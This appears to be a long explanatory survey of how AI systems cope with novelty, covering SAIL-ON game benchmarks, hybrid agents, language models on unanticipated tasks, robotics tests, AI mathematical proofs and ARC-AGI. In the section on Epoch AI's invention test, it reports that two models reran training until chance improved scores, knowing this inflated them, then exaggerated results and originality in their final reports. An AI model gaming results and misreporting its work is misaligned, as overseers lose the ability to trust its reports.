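Boult and colleagues define novelty *to the agent* without using a distance. An input is novel to an agent if the agent cannot match it to any state it knows, or assigns it to a special category for novel inputs. If an agent confidently mistakes a new object for a familiar one, the object is a world novelty but is not novel to the agent.

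*Regret* measures whether a change matters:

R = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*)

Here ℓ is the loss in world w, a is the action the agent took and a* is the best action available. If a program that was optimal in the old world has no regret in the new one, it can safely ignore the change.

Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole with a designed controller. At each step, the controller uses built-in physics equations to simulate a push to the left and a push to the right, then picks the one that leaves the pole closer to upright. They changed gravity or the pole's length without correcting the controller's equations. When the changes were within reasonable limits, the controller performed as well as before, although all its simulations were wrong. But a constant sideways force on the cart reduced its performance, and a stronger force reduced it more.

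The difference arises because the controller only has to choose between two pushes. Gravity affects how fast the pole falls, but a pole leaning to the right still needs a push to the right. A sideways force can change which push is correct. The braking formula was more vulnerable to a wrong value for grip because the car needed the actual stopping distance.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent enters them, and gives formal tests for the eight types. It rejects defining novelty by an agent's experience because two agents with different histories would then not face the same novelty, so a test could not compare them. SAIL-ON's trials need the environment-based definition because they present every agent with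 the same change.

### Two scores for a reaction

Holder and colleagues describe two measures of how well an agent plays after a change. The *reaction score* compares the agent with the baseline's earlier performance:

reaction = (agent after) / (baseline before)

The other measure is the agent's *share of later performance*:

share = (agent after) / (agent after + baseline after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of games before the change and 30 per cent after it, while the tested agent wins 60 per cent after it. The reaction score is 60/80 = 0.75, and the share is 60/(60 + 30) = 0.67. After the change, the agent wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before it, and twice as often as a program that ignores the change. A share of 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline.

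Both scores are necessary because a change can make a game easier or harder for everyone. If no player could win more than 60 per cent of games under the new rules, a reaction score of 0.75 would be the best possible. The share can also mislead. If an agent wins 4 per cent of its games and the baseline wins 1 per cent, the agent's share is 0.8, even though both rarely win.

In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe a case from Angry Birds in which a change made the game much harder. Their agent then scored only about a seventh of what the baselines had scored before the change. Over the last ten levels, however, its share was 0.74, meaning it scored nearly three times as much as the baselines. The agent did not improve over the 100 changed levels, so it must have coped about as well at the start as at the end. SAIL-ON also calculated the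 share separately for the first and last tenth of the games after a change. A share that is high from the start suggests resilience, while one that rises suggests adaptation.

### Angry Birds with altered physics

*NovPhy* is a set of Angry Birds levels from the Australian National University, which supplied one of SAIL-ON's evaluation teams. The player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs, sometimes indirectly by making objects roll, fall or slide. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) combined five such physical tasks with one change from each of the eight types, and designed the levels so that nobody could solve them without dealing with the change.

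They tested 47 people and 11 programs. The people were not experienced players, and some had never played. Three of the programs were hand-written and came from an annual Angry Birds competition. One of these, Eagle's Wing, chooses from five strategies, such as shooting at unprotected pigs. Another group used a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which learns to estimate how much reward each shot will bring. One version stopped learning before the trials, a second kept learning in the usual way, and a third had an added component, NAPPING, designed to help it adapt to novelty.

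The table shows the percentage of changed levels that people and programs passed late in a trial, meaning the last two of four levels for people and the last 20 of 40 for programs.

| Change | People | Eagle's Wing | DQN, fixed | DQN, still learning | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig or block in a new colour | 95 | 40 | 65 | 66 | 79 |
| Fan that blows objects sideways | 85 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 73 |
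| Stronger updraught | 78 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 56 |
| Magnetic wooden balls | 69 | 30 | 10 | 24 | 75 |
| Slingshot on the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down gravity | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Updraught that now pushes down | 78 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 45 |
| Storm after the first bird | 76 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 21 |

The fixed network did better with the new colour and the storm, and the hand-written program, Eagle's Wing, did better with the magnets, so neither had a general advantage. Ordinary further learning helped only a little, while NAPPING helped a great deal with five of the changes.

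The learned programs had an advantage in this comparison, because Gamage and colleagues trained them on the unchanged version of each kind of level and told them when the change began. The hand-written programs had neither the training nor the warning. People had no warning either, but they correctly detected the change in 96 per cent of trials, usually on the first level where it appeared. Datalab, the best of the hand-written programs at detection, detected it in about 45 per cent.

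The rows for the slingshot and gravity show how a designed part can limit a learned one. The networks chose what to aim at, but relied on supplied software to calculate the bird's path. That software was written for a slingshot on the left and gravity that pulls downwards, and learning about targets could not correct it. With upside-down gravity, a program that fired at random passed 3 per cent of levels, more than any other program.

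Langley had suggested that agents would recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to how things interact. The new colour was the easiest change for most programs, but the DQN with NAPPING handled magnetic balls almost as well as the new colour and failed completely when the slingshot was moved. Recovery depended more on whether the change affected a part that the program could revise.

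### Hybrids that repair part of a model

Several SAIL-ON teams built hybrids that keep an explicit model of their world and change only the part that fails. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, describe one that makes a pogo stick in a small grid world based on Minecraft. People wrote the planner's knowledge, which lists what each action requires and what it should achieve. The program handles a change as follows:

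1. It makes a plan and carries it out step by step.
2. If a step does not have its expected effect, the program stops following the plan.
3. It uses reinforcement learning to find a new way past that step. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a situation from which the planner can finish the job, and loses a point for most other moves.
4. It stores the new skill, returns to the plan and uses the skill whenever the same step fails again.

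In one test, RAPid-Learn could no longer get rubber from ordinary trees. It had to stand one block away from a new rubber tree and place a tap beside it. Its planner alone could not have found this solution, because the planner's vocabulary could not express "one block away". RAPid-Learn adapted after about 28,500 moves and then succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Two purely learned programs, which had mastered the original task and continued training, never found a reliable solution.

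The learned programs did adapt to the other four changes, such as a fire on the crafting table that the program had to put out with water. RAPid-Learn took 2,350 to 8,610 moves on these, while the faster of the learned programs took 68,600 to 176,000. Their final success rates were closer. RAPid-Learn's was higher on three of the changes, but on the fourth it was 86 per cent, against 93 per cent for the learned program.

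Much of this speed comes from what people supplied. RAPid-Learn could already do the rest of the task and had to relearn only one step. It was also built to try new objects and actions first, on the assumption that they were connected with the problem. It can respond only to changes that make a step fail, so it would miss a new shortcut. It also assumes the goal stays the same.

*WorldCloner* learns its explicit model, which shows that a model made of rules need not be designed by people. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) explain that each rule specifies a range of situations, an action and its effect. When an action has an unexpected result, the program can split the old rule and add a new one after a single observation. A neural network chooses the program's moves and, after a change, trains on a mixture of 60 per cent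 real experience and 40 per cent experience simulated with the revised rules.

They compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method with no model of the world, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural model and trains only on simulated experience. The table shows how many real moves each system needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change in a grid world | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
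|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 learned about the new key in fewer moves than WorldCloner but needed more than 200 times as many training updates. The harmless lava opened a shorter route that DreamerV2 never found. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, and the old route still worked, so it never tried the lava and never learned that this prediction was wrong. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their behaviour varied slightly, but both took more than 25,000 moves to react.

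WorldCloner could update its rules after one failed attempt with the old key, but its network needed almost a million moves to settle on a new routine. This is far from SAIL-ON's aim of recovery from limited experience.

### Lessons from the programme

The detailed results above do not come from tests that hid the novelty from the builders. Goel and colleagues wrote the changes that their own programs faced, as did Balloch and colleagues, and Gamage and colleagues trained the learned programs for their own levels. This may have inflated the hybrids' results in particular. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tests are hard for outside reviewers to check, but consider the secrecy essential. Their article reports general lessons from the programme's three major evaluations but does not give a full account of the scores.

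Agents coped with novelty through a mixture of adaptation and resilience. The CartPole controller under altered gravity is a simple example of resilience.

Reacting well to novelty also did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. NovPhy offers some evidence from human players. When the updraught became stronger in the simplest levels, players who did not notice adapted as well as those who did, since they only had to adjust their aim a little. In three other combinations of task and change, however, players who took longer to notice tended to do worse. An agent can evidently do without detection when ordinary corrections are enough, but it may need detection when a change requires a different plan.

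Identifying the type of novelty did not significantly help agents adapt either. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues) gives an example from *HYDRA*, a hybrid that plans with a hand-written model and adjusts the model's numbers when its predictions fail. In simulated air missions, advanced enemy jets sometimes appeared and shot down HYDRA's aircraft. HYDRA often misidentified the cause and increased the range of the enemy's ground missiles in its model. It then planned a route further from the missiles, which happened to avoid the jets as well.

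Games differed from recognition tasks because a game-playing agent gets feedback from every move and can experiment, whereas an image classifier has to ask someone for the correct labels. Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to measure a change's difficulty in advance, because the difficulty depends on the agent. For example, moving the slingshot hardly hindered people but made every program fail.

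### How far toy domains carry over

Langley recommended simulators because the real world offers few opportunities to introduce novelty in a controlled way. However, the simulated tests pose a much simpler problem. In a typical trial, one change occurs and lasts until the end, and a score immediately shows how much damage it has done. Waymo's cars, by contrast, had to deal with a blackout, overloaded staff and one another at the same time.

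Molineaux and colleagues point out that experts also designed most of the changes by hand, each for a single environment, so results in one game may not apply to another. Their framework is meant to generate changes automatically across many environments. Boult and colleagues argue that any such generator still produces a closed world if a list of starting worlds and permitted transformations defines everything that can happen. Hidden tests, including the unseen games of the later benchmark ARC-AGI-3, can surprise an agent's builders only with things the test's designers thought of.

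HYDRA is one of the few systems whose performance has been measured after a move to a more realistic setting. After it worked in Angry Birds, Minecraft and CartPole, Chao and colleagues tested it in two military simulators. In each mission, aircraft had to destroy a target without being hit by missiles. The more detailed simulator added noise, partial information and chains of random events. They compared HYDRA with a baseline that used the same planner but never repaired its model.

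| Missions that destroyed the target after the change | Baseline, detailed simulator | HYDRA, simpler simulator | HYDRA, detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles with a longer range | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| A target that is harder to destroy | 0% | 100% | 64% |
| Severe weather on the route | 0% | 85% | 71% |

HYDRA kept an advantage over the baseline in the detailed simulator, but its success rate against the longer-range missiles fell almost to zero. Its aircraft still survived 64 per cent of those missions, while the baseline's survived none.

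Even these results depended on human preparation. Searching every possible correction would have taken too long, so Chao and colleagues chose by hand which parts of the model HYDRA could adjust. These included missile range, the target's toughness and zones of bad weather.

Adaptation also made HYDRA less reliable when nothing had changed. In the detailed simulator, it raised false alarms in 22 per cent of the trials with longer-range missiles and 17 per cent of those with a tougher target. Before the change, it destroyed the target in 78 per cent of missions in the first set of trials and 83 per cent in the second, while the baseline succeeded every time.

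## Language models on tasks they were not built for

HYDRA could repair only the parts of its model that people had made adjustable. Older voice assistants have a similar limit, because they can do only the jobs that people listed for them. A language model has no such list, and users often give it work that no developer described in advance. It is hard to tell how far such work goes beyond the training, because the training text is so large that few requests are certain to be new.

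### A list of intents

The designers of a typical voice assistant of the 2010s defined a set of *intents*, which were jobs such as setting a timer, with blanks for details such as its length. A trained speech recogniser turned the user's words into text, a classifier picked the intent that fit best, and hand-written code carried it out. "Wake me at seven" and "set an alarm for 7 am" could lead to the same code.

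Suppose a cook asks when to put the potatoes in so they are ready with the chicken. The assistant may have a clock, a timer and both recipes, but it cannot combine them unless someone wrote an intent for coordinating dishes. It either apologises, which is a fallback, or picks the nearest intent and sets a timer the cook didn't ask for. Such an assistant is a hybrid whose learned parts handle accents and odd phrasing, but every new task requires maintainer repair, much as every new disk drive did for XCON.

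A language model takes any text as input and continues it, so it can attempt the cook's question. But it has no fixed list of tasks to rule out requests it can't handle, so it usually produces an answer whether or not it can do the job. Developers have to train it to decline or express doubt.

### Why predicting text produces other skills

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

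L(θ) = −Σₜ ln P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually came next at position t. The loss is small when the model gave the actual tokens high probabilities.

Many skills reduce the loss, although none appears in the formula. Suppose the training text contains "417 + 286 = 703", and each digit is one token. A model that can only guess among ten digits has a loss of ln 10 = 2.3 per digit, or 6.9 for the whole answer. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of only 0.3 for the whole answer. Memorising sums would not achieve this in general, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and most never appear in any text, but a procedure for adding would work for all of them. Similarly, a model predicts the second half of a bilingual page better if it can translate, and the last line of a detective story better if it can follow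 the clues.

This explains why training favours such skills, but training does not guarantee them. KataGo could have learned a reliable way to count liberties in rings, but it didn't because rings were too rare in training to matter. Variety in the data helps. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, notes that researchers kept the same prediction objective from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and added more text from the web. Almost every new page contained something the model had not seen, so it could not predict the text from memory alone.

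### Learning a task from the prompt

*In-context learning* means that a model takes up a task from instructions or examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. If c is the text that describes the task and x is a new case, the model gives each possible answer y the probability

P_θ(y | c, x)

Changing a language model's prompt changes its task. For example, a user might write that "sea" becomes "aes" and "cold" becomes "dloc", then ask about "lamp". A capable model answers "pmal", although the user never said to reverse the letters.

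In-context learning probably comes from the structure of ordinary documents. Glossaries, quizzes and price lists repeat a pattern, and a model predicts the tenth entry better if it works out the pattern from the first nine. In-context learning is therefore a form of adaptation, like ANYmal's use of recent sensor readings to detect soft ground. The adaptation ends when the text leaves the model's input, unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

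GPT-3 popularised the method of giving a language model a new task through instructions or examples in its prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on three-digit additions written in plain text. It got 34 per cent right with an instruction alone, 66 per cent with one worked example and about 80 per cent with more examples. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the test additions and found only 17, so memorisation of those sums cannot explain the results. GPT-3 also made errors such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But it got only 9 per cent of five-digit additions right, so it had not learned the general procedure that children learn at school.

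Examples in a prompt may give the model information it never had, or they may only indicate which of its existing skills the user wants. GPT-3's training text contained plenty of arithmetic, so the examples may mostly have indicated which skill to use. To separate the two effects, researchers need a task whose content is missing from the training data.

### Were these tasks unanticipated?

Three-digit addition comes fairly close to being an unanticipated task for GPT-3. OpenAI set no arithmetic objective, but the web text it collected included sums and explanations of how to do them. The developers did expect the model to be able to do tasks they had not listed, without knowing which ones. OpenAI had shown in 2019 that GPT-2 could attempt translation and summarising without special training, and it tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks because it expected similar results.

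Later models are harder to judge because developers deliberately train them for a growing number of tasks. Vedder describes how laboratories moved from training on raw web text to selected conversations and code, and then to reinforcement learning. If a company gives a model thousands of spreadsheet exercises, the model's skill with spreadsheets is intended, but outsiders seldom see the full list of exercises.

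A case from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model was built for a task. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations of computer use and 3D modelling. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the painting astonishingly good after five iterations. The launch demonstrations don't show whether OpenAI had prepared the model for robotics. Perhaps nobody there had planned for a painting robot, but a company with robotics staff may well have included robot data in training.

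### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some researchers argued that language models gain unplanned abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy on arithmetic stayed close to zero as the models grew, then rose sharply at about 13 billion weights. Accuracy on other tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, followed similar curves. If such jumps are real, a developer who tests a small model may get no warning of what a larger one can do.

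Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has n digits, a model gets each one right with probability p, and errors are independent. Under an all-or-nothing score, the share of correct answers is

A = pⁿ

The table applies this to ten-digit answers from six imaginary models, each ten times larger than the one before.

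| Relative size | Digits right, out of ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises almost in a straight line, while the last column looks as if the ability appeared late and suddenly. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the second model would more likely than not get none right, and a researcher might conclude that it cannot add at all. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 60 right.

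Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic curves became smooth, and larger tests showed that the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scores, both of which give no credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities appear to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

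Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but did not think it explained every case. Exact matching also makes practical sense, because someone who needs a bank balance gains nothing from nine correct digits out of ten. A model can therefore become useful suddenly even when its underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the arithmetic curves better, but their result doesn't make forecasting easy, because a developer must find the measure that improves smoothly before the large model exists.

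The dispute is about whether people could have predicted an ability from smaller models, and it doesn't settle whether anyone specified that ability. GPT-3's addition may have improved smoothly as the models grew, even if no one wrote that skill into the objective.

### A language from one grammar book

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on translation to and from Kalamang, a language almost certainly missing from their training data. Kalamang is spoken in eastern Indonesia by fewer than 200 people and has hardly any presence on the web. The researchers gave the models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and sample sentences, and asked for translations. They scored these with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference.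 The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One of the researchers, who had learned Kalamang from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0.

To test whether the models had applied the rules in the grammar book, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into two parts in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* One part held the example sentences and words with their translations, and the other held the explanations. The researchers gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model from 2024, and used a version of the score that also accounts for word order.

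| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's example sentences make up less than a fifth of its text but account for nearly all of the benefit. A tidier list of the same sentences, with a note on each word's meaning and grammatical role, scored 33.7 for translation into Kalamang, so the explanations added only 0.7 points. For translation into English, adding them lowered the score slightly. Aycock and colleagues also retrained a small translation network on the book's sentences, and its score into Kalamang was within 0.2 points of Gemini's with the whole book.

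Translated example sentences nearly tripled Gemini's score, so it adapted to an unfamiliar language without retraining. But it relied mainly on those examples and made little use of the rules in a linguist's grammar book. It could use grammar for other tasks. When Aycock and colleagues asked it to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged, a short list of the language's features, such as its word order, helped more than the book did. The linguist wrote the book for other linguists rather than for learners, which may explain part of the difference.

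Aycock and colleagues note that Tanzer's team tested only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the human translator may have learned from the test items along the way. Aycock's team used a cheap main model because long prompts were expensive. That model is now several generations old, so its trouble with written explanations doesn't show what the leading models of 2026 can do with the same book.

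### Familiar tasks under altered rules

A second approach changes one rule of a familiar task. Wu and colleagues wrote unusual versions of 11 tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an answer y under the assumptions w of some world. The test changes w and keeps x the same.

Addition in base 9, for example, follows the same steps as ordinary addition, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 35 + 47 = 82. In base 9, the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 83. A model that has learned to add should be able to do this, but one that relies mostly on memorized patterns from base 10 will tend to answer 82. Other altered tasks swapped the knights and bishops on a chessboard or rotated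 the points of the compass.

The models were GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and Anthropic's Claude. All did substantially worse under the altered rules, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. In base 9, such a question might be which number follows 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the task itself than under the original rules.

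The models still beat chance in most of the altered tasks, so they were not simply reciting memorized answers. People also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, even though they can add. But a careful person with pencil and paper can recover almost all of the lost accuracy, whereas step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap for the models of 2023. However, the models were given the new rule in a sentence or two, while AlphaZero needed a programmer and a complete new training run for each change to chess.

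GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and later models are so much better at mathematics that its scores reflect an earlier stage of the technology. The experiment's design remains more relevant than its results. The ARC-AGI puzzles, each of which has its own rule, apply a similar idea to current models.

### Steering a simulated humanoid

Controlling a robot is a further test for language models, because moving a body is very different from continuing a text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, moving a chess piece to give checkmate, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

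For each task, a model had five practice episodes, each in a different scene. It could write notes and code, and only those files were kept. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details such as the melody, starting each with a copy of its files. This extends in-context learning beyond a single conversation, since the model can use its notes from earlier episodes while its weights stay the same.

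| Model | Episodes completed, out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The models did badly at household chores. In 90 attempts across the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. The models presumably have information about what a dishwasher is for, but they seem to lack skill at handling awkward objects, which written descriptions convey poorly.

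How much a language model contributes to a robot's success depends on what lies between the model and the motors. In its own robot experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. The language model then provides the plan, while the controller handles the kind of balance and footwork that ANYmal's network learned.

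*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small, direct comparison between a language model and a designed system. Toropov tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations. On the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts when it worked from camera images and chose the movements itself, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional control program. When Astra had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts at the simpler test. The list may have restricted Astra much as a list of intents restricts a voice assistant, though Astra also had less information to work from. The study used one robot in a fixed arrangement, and a better control program might have narrowed the gap.

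More than one company's tests show this trend. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that evaluates robot software, ranks general language models first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed for robot control. These results are strong evidence that training on other material can help with robots, but weaker evidence that the task was unanticipated, because outsiders do not know how much robot data the models were trained on, and all of them practised before Artificial Analysis scored them.

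### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Mathematics gives better evidence that a model can go beyond its training data, because an open problem has no known proof to copy. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a network of points joined by links. Each point must receive one of k colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at a single point and following the links from there.

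The conjecture covers networks where a few of the rules conflict. For example, it implies that when k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from networks in which no colouring obeys more than 1 per cent. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Many results about the limits of approximate solutions depended on the conjecture.

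OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified the proof. The day after the release, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) quoted messages in *The Mathocalypse* from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Arguments in this field typically represent each possible colour by a long string of bits, called a code, and test a few of the bits. Moshkovitz did not recognise either of the two usual codes in the proof. She called the code it used "completely new" and bizarre, and its recursive construction crazy. She also complained that the paper was almost unreadable without AI help and cited earlier work without explaining why it applied.

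Her judgement matters because she knew the earlier attempts well, but she gave it within a day, and Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the new proofs. Specialists who work through the argument may find that parts of the code are related to existing work elsewhere, which would make the proof less alien, though still not a copy. An earlier AI result did draw on existing work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

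A model that only echoed its sources would tend to repeat the expectations in them. Matrix multiplication is a useful test of whether models do this. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps for large n, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that ω is exactly 9/4. The upper bound comes from a faster method that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

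The proofs therefore contain ideas that were not in the training data in any usable form. But the task was anticipated, because OpenAI had set out to solve open problems and had an advisory group of mathematicians for the results. The conditions were also favourable, since the rules of logic stay fixed, an enormous literature was available for training, and a checker can reject a wrong step. Human mathematicians were close behind. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

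### Epoch AI's invention test

Ideas for training AI have no such checker, so the only way to judge one is to run experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method as a starting point, but had no internet access.

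Epoch measured how much of the human improvement a model recovered:

share of gain = (model's method − starting method) / (SDPO − starting method)

For instance, if the starting method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain would score 51.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent after an adjustment for its slowness. By a more generous count it achieved 35 per cent, but the improvement seemed to come from techniques the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

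In their final reports, both models also exaggerated their results and the originality of their methods. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The final reports mentioned the repeats only in passing or not at all.

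The result is a clear failure to invent on demand, but it comes from a single target, SDPO. That target was also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and the many human ideas that led nowhere in the same period never became targets. Epoch compared the result with the finished paper, which a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched either.

Fable 5 fell short of the SDPO paper's score even when Epoch gave it the paper's text in a separate trial, so lack of originality was not the only obstacle. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several poor experiments. The test no longer measured invention for these models, so Epoch will need a new human discovery each time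 developers update their training data.

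## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games made to be new

Epoch AI's test depended on people having just invented something, but testers can also make up new tasks themselves and keep them secret, as DARPA's evaluation teams did for SAIL-ON. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, did this in 2019 with a collection of grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Designed and learned systems have competed on these puzzles since 2020, and two harder versions have followed.

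### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. Without its weights and averages, his formula for a single task is roughly

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge that builders put into the system. *Experience* is the relevant information it has received since, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond that experience. Suppose one program solves a puzzle after three examples and another solves it after practising on a million similar puzzles. Chollet's measure ranks the second far lower because it had much more experience and faced less novelty. He defined the terms using Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general, so the formula can guide the design of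 tests but isn't a practical way to score them.

A fair test under this definition needs tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how ARC-AGI-1 tries to meet this condition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A rule unique to that puzzle turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so general knowledge doesn't help.

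A small puzzle of this kind might have two examples:

- A black grid contains a blue shape of three cells on the left and a single red cell on the right. In the output, only the blue shape remains.
- Another grid contains a blue shape of two cells on the left and a green shape of five cells on the right. In the output, only the green shape remains.

"Keep the blue shape" and "keep the shape on the left" both fit the first example but not the second. "Keep the largest shape" fits both examples. The test grid has a red shape of six cells and a blue shape of four, so the answer is the red shape alone.

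### From hand-written search to learned solvers

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over a library of hand-written grid operations. Such a program tries chains of operations, such as "separate the shapes, sort them by size, delete all but the first", and keeps any chain that reproduces every example.

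This designed method needs no training data, and when it succeeds it has found an exact rule. But the number of chains to search grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three and a trillion chains of six. The method also can't solve a puzzle that depends on an idea missing from its library. Even so, most solvers used this approach for the next three years. Neural networks did worse because they usually learn a rule from many examples, and each puzzle gives only a few.

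*Test-time training* partly solved that problem. The program takes a network trained on other puzzles and briefly trains it again on the current one. It can hide the output of one example and have the network predict it from the others. Rotating all the grids or swapping their colours turns a handful of examples into hundreds of exercises. The network then answers the real question, and the program discards the changes before the next puzzle. Unlike in-context learning, this method changes the network's weights. People still have to supply the knowledge that a rotated puzzle is valid. A test-time-training entry scored 53.5 per cent in 2024, and ARC Prize (2024) reports that the record rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during that year's contest.

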